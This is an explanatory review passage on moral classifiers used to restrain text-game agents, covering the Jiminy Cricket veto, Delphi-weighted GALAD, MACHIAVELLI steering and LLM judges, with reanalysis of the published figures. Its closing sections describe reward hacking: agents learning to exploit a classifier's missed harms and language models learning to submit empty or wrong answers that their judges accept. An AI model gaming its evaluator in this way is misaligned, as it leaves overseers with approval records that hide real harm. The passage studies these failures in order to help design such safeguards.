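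The labels mark acts that are bad in some respect, even if other considerations outweigh the bad. Stealing a key to free a prisoner, for example, would still count as theft. Annotators marked an event if any one of five moral and legal traditions would consider it relevant, so the labels probably cover more than most people would condemn. The labels are fairly consistent, since two annotators working separately gave the same degree to 95% of a sample of 42 scenarios.

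Hendrycks and colleagues turned the labels and the games' points into three measures:

- **Immorality** is the sum of the degrees of all harms to others in one episode, which is a single attempt at a game lasting up to 100 commands. A theft and a lie add up to 3.
- **Percent Completion** is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns. If a game has 100 points and the agent starts with 40 and ends with 43, it has earned 3 of the remaining 60, or 5%.
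- **Relative Immorality** is Immorality divided by Percent Completion, or the harm done per percentage point of progress.

The Immorality metric weighs three lies the same as one murder, which few people would accept. The researchers note that anyone who disagrees can reweight the degrees, for example by counting a murder as 100 times worse than a theft.

An agent that always started at the beginning would get stuck early and see the same few scenes repeatedly, so the researchers also started it 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along an expert's route through each game. With all five starting points, the agent without a classifier encountered 240% more distinct labelled events.

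### Where the commands come from

A text adventure accepts almost any typed command, and most of them are useless. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) narrowed the choice by training a language model, CALM, on records of people playing such games. CALM proposes a short list of plausible commands for each situation, and a reinforcement learning agent ranks them. This raised the average game score to 69% above that of the best earlier system.

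Hendrycks and colleagues retrained CALM without the 25 Infocom games, so that it could not have learned their solutions. The agent picks one of the proposed commands at random with probability

P(aᵢ) = exp Q(c, aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp Q(c, aⱼ),

where c is the context (what the agent has observed), aᵢ is one of the proposed commands, and the sum runs over all of them. The useful property of this formula is that subtracting x from one command's Q-value divides its odds of being chosen by eˣ. Subtracting 0.5 divides them by about 1.6, and subtracting 10 divides them by about 22,000.

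### The veto and two weaker penalties

As a formula, the veto is:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is the classifier's score for the command, which is written as a sentence beginning with "I". The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score is above the cut-off τ and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ is 10.

The classifier was RoBERTa-large, trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. To choose the threshold τ, the researchers had CALM generate 100 commands at each step of the expert routes and used the games' labels to identify the immoral ones. They set τ to 0.39, where the classifier flagged 10% of the harmless commands. Apart from setting this threshold, they used the labels only for evaluation. In the same test, the classifier gave a randomly chosen immoral command a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

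The researchers also tried two milder uses of the classifier. Soft shaping drops the cut-off and subtracts 10 times the score, so it penalizes every command to some degree. Reward shaping subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each flagged command the agent carries out.

These three methods can produce very different results in the jeweller's shop. Suppose the classifier gives "I take ring." a score of 0.55, "I call jeweller." 0.15 and "I leave shop." 0.05. Each cell lists the Q-value, then the probability that the agent chooses that command.

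| Method | Take ring | Call jeweller | Leave shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 9 (94%) | 6 (5%) | 5 (2%) |
| Veto | −1 (0.07%) | 6 (73%) | 5 (27%) |
| Soft shaping | 3.5 (16%) | 4.5 (42%) | 4.5 (42%) |
| Reward shaping, after training | 8.5 (90%) | 6 (7%) | 5 (3%) |

The veto almost eliminates the theft and leaves the relative probabilities of the other two commands unchanged. Under soft shaping, the agent still steals the ring about one time in six. It also loses its preference for calling the jeweller over leaving, because the classifier scored one harmless sentence slightly higher than the other. Across a whole game, many such small differences would interfere with what the agent had learned about earning points.

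Reward shaping hardly affects the theft because the ring is worth five points and the penalty is only 0.5. It has more effect on harmful actions that earn no points. If insulting the jeweller had the same Q-value as leaving, the penalty would lower the odds of the insult, relative to leaving, by about two fifths.

### Results in the 25 games

The researchers trained each agent from all five starting points in every game, for 125 experiments per method, and averaged the results over the last 50 episodes of training. In the table, an oracle is a perfect judge built from the games' own labels. The utility veto replaces the commonsense classifier with a RoBERTa-large model trained on the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, and flags a command if the model rates it as too unpleasant.

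| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| CALM, no classifier | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Utility veto | 2.44 | 3.96 | 0.62 |
| Soft shaping | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Veto | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward shaping with oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |
| Veto with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
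| Human expert | 14.12 | 100.0 | 0.14 |

The veto did best of the four methods that used a trained model. It lowered Immorality at all five starting points. The agent also did less harm at every stage of training, which matters wherever an agent can do real harm while it learns. The researchers also found that stopping the unrestrained agent earlier in each episode would not have given the same benefit, because the agent with the veto did less harm for any given number of commands.

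Soft shaping was worse than the veto on both measures, as the example suggests. The comparison with reward shaping is less conclusive, because the researchers report only one penalty size for each method. A reward penalty of 5 might have done much better than 0.5, or might have stopped the agent from exploring. The two methods were fairly close with the classifier as judge (1.90 and 2.15) but far apart with the oracle (0.13 and 1.26), so the choice of method mattered much more when the verdicts were reliable.

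The utility veto prevented less harm overall than the commonsense veto but more of the most severe harm. Immorality from degree 3 harms alone was 0.040 with the utility model and 0.054 with the commonsense model. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the totals, so nearly all the measured harm came from lesser acts such as theft and trespassing. The agent with the utility veto also had the highest completion score of any trained agent, but almost all of its lead over the agent with the commonsense veto came from one game, *Zork III*.

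### Two mistakes in the reported improvement

The paper's text gives the fall in Immorality as 64%, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is 39%. The researchers probably divided the difference by the smaller number, since 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. They appear to have made the same mistake elsewhere, for example when they describe the difference between 0.054 and 0.040 as a 34% reduction, when it is 26%, and a cut in running time from 5.04 to 3.95 hours as 28%, when it is 22%. The caption of their main results table gives the correct 39%, for Relative Immorality.

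Hendrycks and colleagues also write that Immorality fell in 23 of the 25 games, but their own figures show that it fell in 22 and rose in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*. They repeat both errors in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

The miscount makes little practical difference, but the average hides how uneven the improvement was:

| Game | CALM | With veto |
|---|---|---|
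| *Starcross* | 10.76 | 1.47 |
| *Moonmist* | 9.31 | 2.70 |
| Average of the other 23 games | 2.53 | 1.88 |

*Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for about half of the total fall in Immorality. Immorality still fell by 26% in the other 23 games combined, and the direction of the change is consistent enough across games that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the results for single games are much less certain, because each apparently comes from one training run per starting point.

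The same goes for the finding that the veto did not reduce performance. Average completion was nearly equal, at 3.68% and 3.64%, but it fell by more than half in *Ballyhoo* and doubled in *Enchanter*. These changes could be chance, or the veto could have blocked useful commands in one game and time-wasting ones in the other.

### Harm that the agent had little reason to do

The random agent, which chose among CALM's proposed commands without having learned anything about points, had an Immorality of 2.75. Training for reward raised this only to 3.13. Most of the harm could therefore have come from the commands CALM proposed, rather than from the agent learning that harm earns points. The most extreme example is *Starcross*, where the unrestrained agent did more harm than in any other game, yet its average score was slightly below zero.

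The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a classifier can remove pointless harm. It can, to a useful extent, and an agent that breaks things for no reason is worth correcting. But a conscience is most needed when an agent has a strong incentive to do harm, as it did to steal in the jeweller's shop. Such an agent would lose more by complying, and training would push it harder towards any harmful commands the classifier failed to flag.

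The low completion scores make this hard to test. The expert routes avoid most unnecessary harm, but 24 of the 25 still contain some harm to others (the exception is *Deadline*). About one in six of the rewarded actions on those routes is immoral, so an agent with a perfect veto would have to give up some points or find another way to earn them, and some games may not offer one. The oracle agent's completion score of 3.52% does not settle the question, because an agent that gets stuck so early rarely has to choose between harming someone and finishing the game.

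The oracle agent's lower Relative Immorality (0.04, against 0.14 for the human expert) is not much of an achievement, because the expert's figure includes whatever harm the whole game requires, while the agent's covers only the few easy points it scored.

Language models now get much further. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the same 25 games, with labels based on Jiminy Cricket's. GPT-5 reached 37.8% progress without help. With the games' official hint booklets, it reached 70.0% and finished five games. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models had up to 500 commands and could return to any earlier point in the game. The researchers also measured progress by key puzzles and milestones, since a game's own points can be a poor guide to how far a player has got.

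GPT-5 played much better than the CALM agent but may have done harm at a similar rate. Its average harm score without hints was 17.2 per game, or about 3.4 per 100 commands if it used all 500, compared with 3.13 for the CALM agent. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 continue to 800 commands, its progress rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%, while its harm score rose from 17.2 to 26.2. Similarly, the CALM agents earned most of their points early in each episode but did harm at a steady rate throughout.

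Some of this harm was evidently avoidable. Without hints, o3 and Grok 4 made almost the same progress (30.9% and 31.2%), but their harm scores were 18.7 and 30.4. A veto might have brought Grok 4's harm score closer to o3's, but Phan and colleagues measured harm without trying to reduce it. Harm in these games has since become one of the tests used to compare the safety of leading models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

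### What the classifier could not know

Hendrycks and colleagues take the large gap between the classifier and the oracle (1.90 against 0.13) as a sign that better moral models would improve the agent's behavior. They point out that their classifier got only 63.4% of the hard ETHICS items right. Better models would probably help, but the oracle also knew the situation and the immediate result of each command, because it tried out every proposed command in the game and checked which labels appeared.

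The classifier received only the agent's command, without a description of the scene. When the agent in *Ballyhoo* considered robbing the blind guard, the classifier's entire input would have been "I get glasses." Even a perfect moral judge should let that sentence pass if given nothing else, because nothing in it is wrong. Improving the classifier's moral knowledge cannot close the gap in cases like this, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap these cases account for. To find out, the researchers could have given the same classifier a description of the scene along with each command.

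Even the oracle could choose only from the actions CALM proposed. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its remaining Immorality of 0.13 to situations where the agent could not avoid doing harm. About a third of that 0.13 comes from one game, *The Witness*. A person playing the same scene could have typed something else, such as "wait", but the agent could do so only if CALM had proposed it.

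## Experiments with Delphi and later classifiers in game agents

A veto can only affect which command an agent picks from its list, and in the Infocom games a language model generated that list. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used Delphi to change the list. Its agent, GALAD, did somewhat less harm than an agent with the ETHICS veto and scored slightly more points, though the advantage came from a few games. Later researchers trained classifiers on labels from games or used general-purpose language models as judges.

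### Delphi weights the training examples

A small model with 117 million parameters proposes GALAD's commands. It learned from records of people and programs playing other text adventures. Each training example pairs a situation, c, with a suitable command, a. Ordinary training lowers −log P(a | c), so the model learns to propose what players did, including thefts.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues first had Delphi estimate the probability that each command was bad in its situation. They then used that probability to weight the example's loss:

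L = λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · (−log P(a | c))

The constant λ is 10 for every example. The higher the probability Delphi assigns to a command being bad, the less the model learns from it.

Suppose two of the records come from the jeweller's shop. In one, the player types "take ring", and Delphi puts the probability that this is bad at 0.9. In the other, the player types "call jeweller", and Delphi puts that probability at 0.1. If the model currently gives each command a 5% chance, −log P is about 3 for both. The weighted losses are 10 × 0.1 × 3 = 3 for "take ring" and 10 × 0.9 × 3 = 27 for "call jeweller", so training pushes the model nine times as hard towards calling the jeweller as towards taking the ring.

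It still pushes the model a little towards the theft. No weight is below zero, so the weighting can reduce a bad example's influence but can't train the model to avoid a command. With enough training, the model proposes each command in proportion to its frequency in the records times its weight. If 60% of players took the ring and 40% called the jeweller, the model would propose the theft about 14% of the time. GALAD draws 40 proposals at every step, so the theft would almost certainly be among them. If Delphi's probability were 0.99, the theft would make up less than 2% of proposals and would be missing from about half the sets of 40. The sampling method also drops unlikely words, which should remove some more thefts. Even so, the weighting mainly removes commands to which Delphi gives a probability close to 1.

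Delphi judged the roughly 690,000 training examples before the agent started to play, because its 11 billion parameters would have made it too slow to run at every step. It also received the game's latest text along with the command, whereas the ETHICS classifier received only a sentence such as "I take ring." However, none of the training examples came from the 25 test games, so the small model had to generalize from Delphi's judgments to scenes that Delphi had not judged.

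### GALAD against the ETHICS veto

Ammanabrolu and colleagues used the same 25 games and five starting points as Hendrycks and colleagues, and trained each agent five times. They changed the harm score to count every harmful event equally, whatever its severity, and to include harm to the agent itself. The scores below are therefore lower than the earlier ones for similar behavior.

| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion (%) | Harm per percentage point |
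|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no classifier | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| ETHICS veto | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| ETHICS veto, trained on GALAD's records | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |

The researchers report a 25% reduction in harm and a 4% gain in performance. The 25% refers to harm per percentage point of progress, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33, while total harm fell by 15%. The 4% compares GALAD with a different agent, the one in the third row. GALAD's completion score was 11% higher than that of the original ETHICS veto, but every agent earned less than 4% of the available points.

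GALAD did less harm than the ETHICS veto on average, but across the 25 games it did less harm in 12, more in 12, and the same amount in one. Three games (*Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*) account for almost the whole difference. The average scores hardly varied between training runs, so luck in training doesn't explain it. But with a different selection of games, the ETHICS veto could easily have done less harm than GALAD.

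The comparison in the third row is more favorable to GALAD. The original ETHICS veto agent took its proposals from a model trained only on human play. When the researchers added GALAD's second set of records to the training data, harm rose by 46%. (They give 31%, apparently because they divided by the larger number.) The added records contain only commands that change something in the game, so the agent probably wasted fewer moves and did more damage. GALAD learned from the same records and did 42% less harm than this agent.

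The clearest evidence that Delphi's judgments mattered comes from an agent trained with the weights reversed, so that its model learned most from the commands Delphi rated worst. It scored 2.20 for harm, against 1.26 for GALAD. Oddly, that is slightly less than the 2.35 scored by the CALM agent, which had no moral guidance. These two agents learned from different records, and the researchers did not test GALAD without weighting, so it isn't clear how much harm Delphi removed and how much the reversed weights added.

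### Delphi as a penalty and as a veto

The same study also tried Delphi in the two more familiar roles, as a veto and as a penalty. The full model was too slow to run during play, so Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained a smaller version with fewer than a billion parameters. Even this version made training up to five times slower. The agents' names, such as GALAD+PS for policy shaping, suggest that they kept the weighted proposals and added the veto or penalty, though their description is unclear on this.

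| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| With a Delphi veto | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| With a Delphi reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| With an oracle veto | 0.45 | 3.52 |

GALAD did best without penalties or vetoes. The researchers conclude that these give the agent two competing goals while it learns, and that teaching the agent beforehand what not to do is easier. They may be right, but the comparison also changed the moral classifier. The small Delphi is presumably less accurate than the full one, and its input was limited to 128 word pieces, which is too short for many scenes.

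The poor result for the reward penalty is relevant to whether Hendrycks and colleagues would have done better with a larger one. Here the penalty was 10 times how unacceptable the action seemed, and the agent lost about a third of its points without doing less harm. One likely reason is that a graded penalty also slightly penalizes harmless commands. These games award points so rarely that many small penalties can outweigh them.

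The oracle's 0.45 shows that better verdicts would still have prevented a good deal of harm, but it is a strangely weak result for a perfect judge. With severity counted, the oracle agent scored 0.53, about four times the score of Hendrycks and colleagues' oracle agent. In *The Lurking Horror*, it did at least as much harm as GALAD did without the oracle. The researchers don't explain the weak result, but the proposed actions may have included no harmless alternative, or the oracle may not have worked as intended.

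### Whether people agree with the games' labels

All these scores depend on the labels in the games' source code. Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked the labels by showing crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. Five workers judged whether each moment raised a moral issue, whether the player's action was good or bad, whom it affected, and how serious it was on the original scale from 1 to 3.

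The crowdworkers saw a moral issue in 81% of the moments. They agreed with the label on whether the moment was good or bad in 67%, on that and who was affected in 50%, and on the full label, which also covers severity, in 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found much closer agreement between two of their own annotators, but those two had learned the same rules. The crowdworkers had read the same examples of each grade but were told to use their own judgment.

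Part of the disagreement is by design, since the labels ignore the player's reasons and the workers could consider them. Two workers gave the same full answer only 35% of the time, so 24% agreement with the label is poor but not absurd. On good or bad alone, however, pairs of workers agreed 83% of the time, clearly more often than they agreed with the labels.

An agent's harm score in these games is therefore a count of events that the labelling rules treat as harmful, and people who follow the story will judge many of those events differently. This disagreement matters little for large differences, such as the one between an agent with no conscience and one with a perfect judge, but much more for small ones, such as 1.26 against 1.48. If one agent's recorded harms were mostly disputed, relabelling could reverse the order. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the workers would also be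 marked wrong wherever they disagree with the labels. The same doubt applies to the earlier results with the ETHICS veto and to GPT-5's harm scores, because Phan and colleagues based their labels on the same set.

The check also can't show how many harmful acts the labels miss, because the researchers sampled only moments that already had a label.

The labels for good behavior can be just as strange. The researchers printed a few randomly chosen transcripts in which GALAD behaved well. In one, the agent picks up a packet of snacks in a kitchen, fails to microwave it because the door is closed, tries to get into the microwave, and tries to pick up the snacks it is already holding. The game records a small good to the agent itself.

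### Games in which harm pays

The Infocom agents rarely had to choose between scoring and behaving well, but agents in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, often do. The benchmark consists of 134 interactive stories, labeled for killing, deception, stealing and other harms, in which the player picks from a short list of actions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a scene in which an old enemy holds the player at gunpoint until a friend distracts the enemy. The player can then shoot him, grab his rifle or kick his legs away. Eliminating him is one of the game's goals, so an agent that pursues only the game's goals has a reason to shoot.

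The benchmark came with its own artificial conscience, which lowered the Q-values of harmful choices while the agent was learning. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that it improved the agent's behavior on ten kinds of harm and worsened it on three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest this is because ETHICS, which supplied the training data, does not clearly mark white lies and similar acts as wrong. That is plausible, but the result may also depend on the games. When Mujtaba and colleagues retrained agents with and without a conscience on ten of the games, those with one deceived and trespassed less.

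### Steering an agent after training

The program by Mujtaba and colleagues blends a trained agent's probabilities with a classifier's at every choice:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

P_agent comes from the trained agent's Q-values, and P_attribute comes from a classifier that favors actions without the unwanted attribute. The weight α sets how much influence the classifier has. The table gives points as a percentage of those available and violations as a percentage of those in random play.

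| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 29.67 | 162 |
| Agent trained with an artificial conscience | 27.65 | 106 |
| α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 |

In MACHIAVELLI, the plain agent committed 62% more violations than a random player, so it learned to do harm by learning to score. The increase was only 14% in the Infocom games, which makes MACHIAVELLI a much better test of a conscience.

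On these totals, the conscience applied during training did far better than the mixture. It reduced violations by 35% and the agent's score by only 7%. With α = 0.2, the mixture had the same number of violations, but the score fell by 35%. The researchers highlight the 62-point fall in violations at α = 0.5, but a random player achieves the same reduction.

The formula explains much of the drop in score. The mixture changes every choice, whereas a veto intervenes only when the classifier flags something, and the classifier has no information about points. At α = 0.5, the classifier chooses about half the moves. One wrong move in a long story can block all later progress, so the agent kept only about a fifth of its lead over random play. An even mixture can also still select a harmful action that the agent strongly prefers.

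The totals are somewhat unfair to the method, though. Each version of the agent tried to avoid just one kind of harm, and the table averages over versions that ignored all the others. Its results on the harm it was meant to avoid are much better:

| Violations (random play = 100) | Plain agent | Conscience during training | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 | 30 |
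| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 | 34 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 114 | 75 | 47 | 29 |

This could suit an operator who wanted above all to prevent killing and did not mind an agent that scored like a random player. The evidence is weaker for stealing, spying and trespassing, where the reductions were not statistically significant because there were only ten games and the plain agent's results were very uneven. Mujtaba and colleagues also give two different figures for physical harm at α = 1, 62 and 91.

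The researchers trained ModernBERT, a fairly small language model, on the benchmark's other games, with the same kind of labels that later determined the agent's score. Their classifiers therefore learned what counts as deception in MACHIAVELLI from thousands of similar scenes, an advantage that Delphi and the ETHICS classifier lacked. They still raised many false alarms because most of the labelled harms are rare. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to detect labelled harms in new stories of a familiar type, but it provides no evidence that judgments about everyday life, like those in the Norm Bank, would transfer to an unfamiliar setting. Repeating the experiment in another setting would first require labelling many scenes there.

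Steered agents that killed and physically harmed others less also tended to deceive and spy more. The researchers think this is because the stories often let the player lie instead of killing. Lying may well be better than killing, but an operator who restrained only an agent's killing might not expect it to lie more.

Mujtaba and colleagues also used the same program to reverse the conscience in agents that had learned with one, by setting the classifiers to favor harm. At α = 0.8, killing rose from 102 to 163 and deception from 98 to 162, both at least as high as in the plain agent. The researchers present this as a way to undo mistaken training, and it would be useful for that. But whoever controls the setting can also switch an agent from avoiding deception to seeking it, without retraining anything.

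### General-purpose models as judges

Some recent experiments use no specially trained moral classifier. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 played *Pendragon Rising*, a MACHIAVELLI game, while five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 restrained its choices. Violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward it earned without restraint. This looks like a much better trade-off than the mixture offered, but it comes from ten runs of a single game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, using the benchmark's categories instead of its human labels, so the results would omit any harm the model fails to recognise.

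Other researchers reward an agent for its reasons. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trained language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. The reward was

R = R_game + 0.5 · R_reasoning

where R_reasoning is a score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives to the agent's written reasoning. The criteria include whether the reasoning is consistent with duty-based ethics and whether it supports the action. This could catch an agent that cooperates only for show, which a classifier that receives "I cooperate" cannot do. But the study did not check the judge against human moral judgments. An agent trained this way learns to write what Claude Sonnet 4.6 approves of, and nobody has measured how closely that matches what people would approve of.

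*MoralReason* (2025) uses a cruder reward, based partly on keywords in the reasoning, and suggests learned evaluators as a possible improvement. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a separate judge for each moral value instead of learned judgments. After every action, each judge scores it by weighing explicit arguments for and against it, and the combined score becomes the agent's reward. People can read and dispute those arguments, but someone has to supply them for each new setting.

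### Delphi in conversations and stories

Outside games, researchers have mostly used Delphi to improve text. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) introduced a dataset of 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something problematic and the other responds constructively. It also introduced Canary, a model that rates how much caution a conversation needs and writes a relevant rule, such as "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." The ratings run from casual to needing intervention, and the three grades of caution in between preserve disagreement among the annotators, which Delphi's single labels do not.

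The researchers built Canary from T5-large, the same base as the small Delphi. Training it on the Norm Bank first raised the share of ratings it got right from 73.4% to 77.1%. Training it first on Social Chemistry instead, which makes up most of the Norm Bank, brought no improvement (73.1%), so the gain must have come from the other sources or from the way the Delphi team rewrote the examples. Some of the gain may be due to familiarity, because the conversations were based on situations in Social Chemistry, ETHICS and the bias dataset, all of which are also in the Norm Bank.

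Canary's rules can also guide another model. Researchers took 600 conversations that Canary had not rated casual and added its rules to the prompts of GPT-3 and Instruct GPT-3. Human judges preferred the replies written with the rules two to three times as often as those written without them, both overall and for how prosocial they were. When the moral model only gives advice, the language model can adapt that advice to the conversation, so a slightly wrong rule may do less damage than a wrong veto. However, the language model can also fail to follow a good rule.

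A classifier can easily misjudge another model's moral language. The researchers also trained a dialogue model, Prost, to write a rule before each reply. Prost disagreed with toxic Reddit posts more often than the version without rules (38.7% against 14.8%), but an automatic classifier rated more of its replies offensive (19.3% against 6.0%). The researchers think the classifier reacted to words in sentences such as "It's not right to think gays are animals", which repeat an insult to reject it.

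In the story experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Delphi chose among sentences that GPT-2 had proposed for 100 five-sentence stories. One of the methods it beat used a classifier for positive sentiment, so Delphi did more than pick cheerful sentences. Raters found the language no worse. With at most a few hundred training examples for the task, Delphi also detected hate speech better than the general models the team had built it from. Both tasks are close to Delphi's training because they only require it to judge a short text about people. Neither involves an agent that benefits when Delphi approves a bad action.

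## How a classifier's errors affect the agent it judges

A held-out test counts each of a classifier's mistakes once, but an agent can encounter the same mistake thousands of times. If the mistake increases the agent's reward, training leads the agent back to it. To predict an agent's behavior from a classifier's error rate, a designer also needs to know how common harmful actions are, how many ways the agent can do harm, and what the program does when the classifier flags something.

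### Most flags are wrong when harm is rare

The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained for the MACHIAVELLI stories were about 89% accurate on average. They also caught about 90% of the harmful choices, a measure called recall. Anyone planning a veto would want a third number as well: precision, the share of flags that are correct. The researchers don't print it, but they do print F1, a score that combines precision and recall, so precision follows from

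precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

Take trespassing. About 100 choices involved it and about 20,000 did not. The classifier's accuracy was 93.5% and its recall 96.6%, so it must have flagged about 97 trespasses and 1,300 harmless choices. Only 7% of its flags were correct. The same arithmetic gives the precision of the other classifiers, and roughly how common each harm was:

| Harm | Share of all choices | Harmful choices flagged | Flags that are correct |
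|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 4.2% | 85% | 29% |
| Physical harm | 4.0% | 96% | 45% |
| Killing | 1.0% | 94% | 11% |
| Unfair treatment | 0.7% | 67% | 1% |
| Stealing | 0.6% | 98% | 6% |
| Trespassing | 0.5% | 97% | 7% |

The difference between the classifiers for physical harm and stealing is mostly due to how rare stealing is. They wrongly flag similar shares of harmless choices, about 5% and 8% respectively, but physical harm is about seven times as common as stealing. Training made matters worse because Mujtaba and colleagues gave each classifier equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, although harmful choices are rarer in practice.

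They deliberately chose high recall, and argue that false alarms pose less risk in these games because they only make the agent more cautious. This seems to understate the risk, partly because false alarms add up over a long task. The trespassing classifier flags 6.5% of harmless choices. If a task needs ten specific harmless moves, a veto with that error rate blocks at least one of them about half the time (1 − 0.935¹⁰ = 49%). Hendrycks and colleagues set their cut-off where the classifier flagged 10% of harmless commands, which would raise the figure to 65%. Their agents earned so few points that they rarely had to complete such a sequence, which may be part of why the veto appeared not to lower their scores.

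False alarms can also let harm through, because a veto has no effect when the classifier flags every option. Suppose a scene offers two actions, a trespass that the agent prefers and a harmless one. The classifier misses the trespass 3.4% of the time. If its errors are independent, it flags both actions another 6.3% of the time, and the agent then trespasses. False alarms would cause about two thirds of the failures.

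The 7% figure describes all the choices on offer, but an agent drawn to harm picks the harmful ones more often. If 5% of the choices the agent would make were trespasses, about 44% of the choices the same classifier stopped would be trespasses. The program that Mujtaba and colleagues built also compares the scores of the actions in a scene instead of flagging them, so a false alarm does no damage as long as the harmful alternative scores higher still. Even so, the weakest classifier had little effect. With the classifiers in full control, unfair treatment fell only to 90% of its level in random play, whereas a perfect judge brought it down to 23%.

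### Why an agent settles on the harm that passes

Misses are rarer than false alarms in these figures, but an agent that learns from reward can gain far more from them. Suppose the agent in the jeweller's shop has 20 ways to steal the ring, such as pocketing it or swapping it for a fake, and the classifier passes each with a probability of 5%. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This assumes independent errors, which overstates the chance, because a model that objects to pocketing the ring will probably also object to slipping it up a sleeve. If all 20 errors always occurred together, the chance would be only 5%, and the true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

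Now suppose that the classifier misses exactly one of the 20 thefts. Each theft has a Q-value of 9, calling the jeweller has 6 and leaving has 5. The veto lowers the other 19 thefts to −1, but the missed one stays at 9. Although the classifier has caught 95% of the available thefts, the agent still steals the ring by the remaining route about 94 times in 100, as often as it did with only one way to steal and no classifier.

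This doesn't require the agent to know anything about the classifier. Early in training, it tries commands more or less at random. The thefts that the classifier flags bring a penalty or are blocked, while the one it misses earns five points, so the agent repeats that one more often.

People who looked for Delphi's failures searched in a similar way, trying many wordings and keeping the ones that worked. But they posted the outrageous verdicts they got, so the Delphi team could retrain on them. When an agent finds a theft that the classifier doesn't flag, it repeats the theft, and the program's log shows only approved actions. The agent's search is also narrower. It has no reason to return to a classifier's mistake that earns no points, so many of Delphi's silliest verdicts would have been harmless in a game.

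Which of a classifier's errors an agent learns to exploit depends on the agent's own habits as well as on the classifier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems, with other language models judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, the researchers taught the model to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at various low rates, and multiplied each rate by the share of such answers that the judge accepted. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of empty answer to take over was the one with the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most readily took over first in only six of those runs.

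A list of a moral classifier's worst verdicts poorly predicts what an agent will do, because it leaves out how often the agent tries each act. Suppose the agent tries one kind of theft on 4% of its visits and the classifier approves it 10% of the time. That theft gets through four times as often as one the agent tries on 0.1% of visits and the classifier always approves. Correcting the best-known error may not help much. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of empty answer, and each time the model switched to a different kind.

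The same experiments suggest that an agent may never learn to exploit a classifier's errors if it has honest ways to earn rewards or rarely tries anything harmful. The model exploited the judges only on hard problems, where it seldom earned a reward honestly and the reward for an accepted empty answer stood out. When the researchers skipped the step that taught it to give empty answers, it produced almost none and did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 steps of training.

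If an agent trained against a classifier finds an error it can exploit, the classifier's measured error rate is no longer a good guide to how often it will wrongly approve that agent's answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, recorded how often judges accepted wrong answers to school maths problems as a model trained against them. The strongest of the main judges accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at the start and 47% to 54% later on, while the others ended up accepting 76% to 99%. The judges stayed the same, but the model drifted towards the wrong answers they accept, such as a fluent solution whose last sum is wrong. Its accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. Within a family of models, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Wang could detect the drift because the maths problems have known answers. Without such an answer key, a moral classifier's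 rising approval rate would look like an improvement in the agent.

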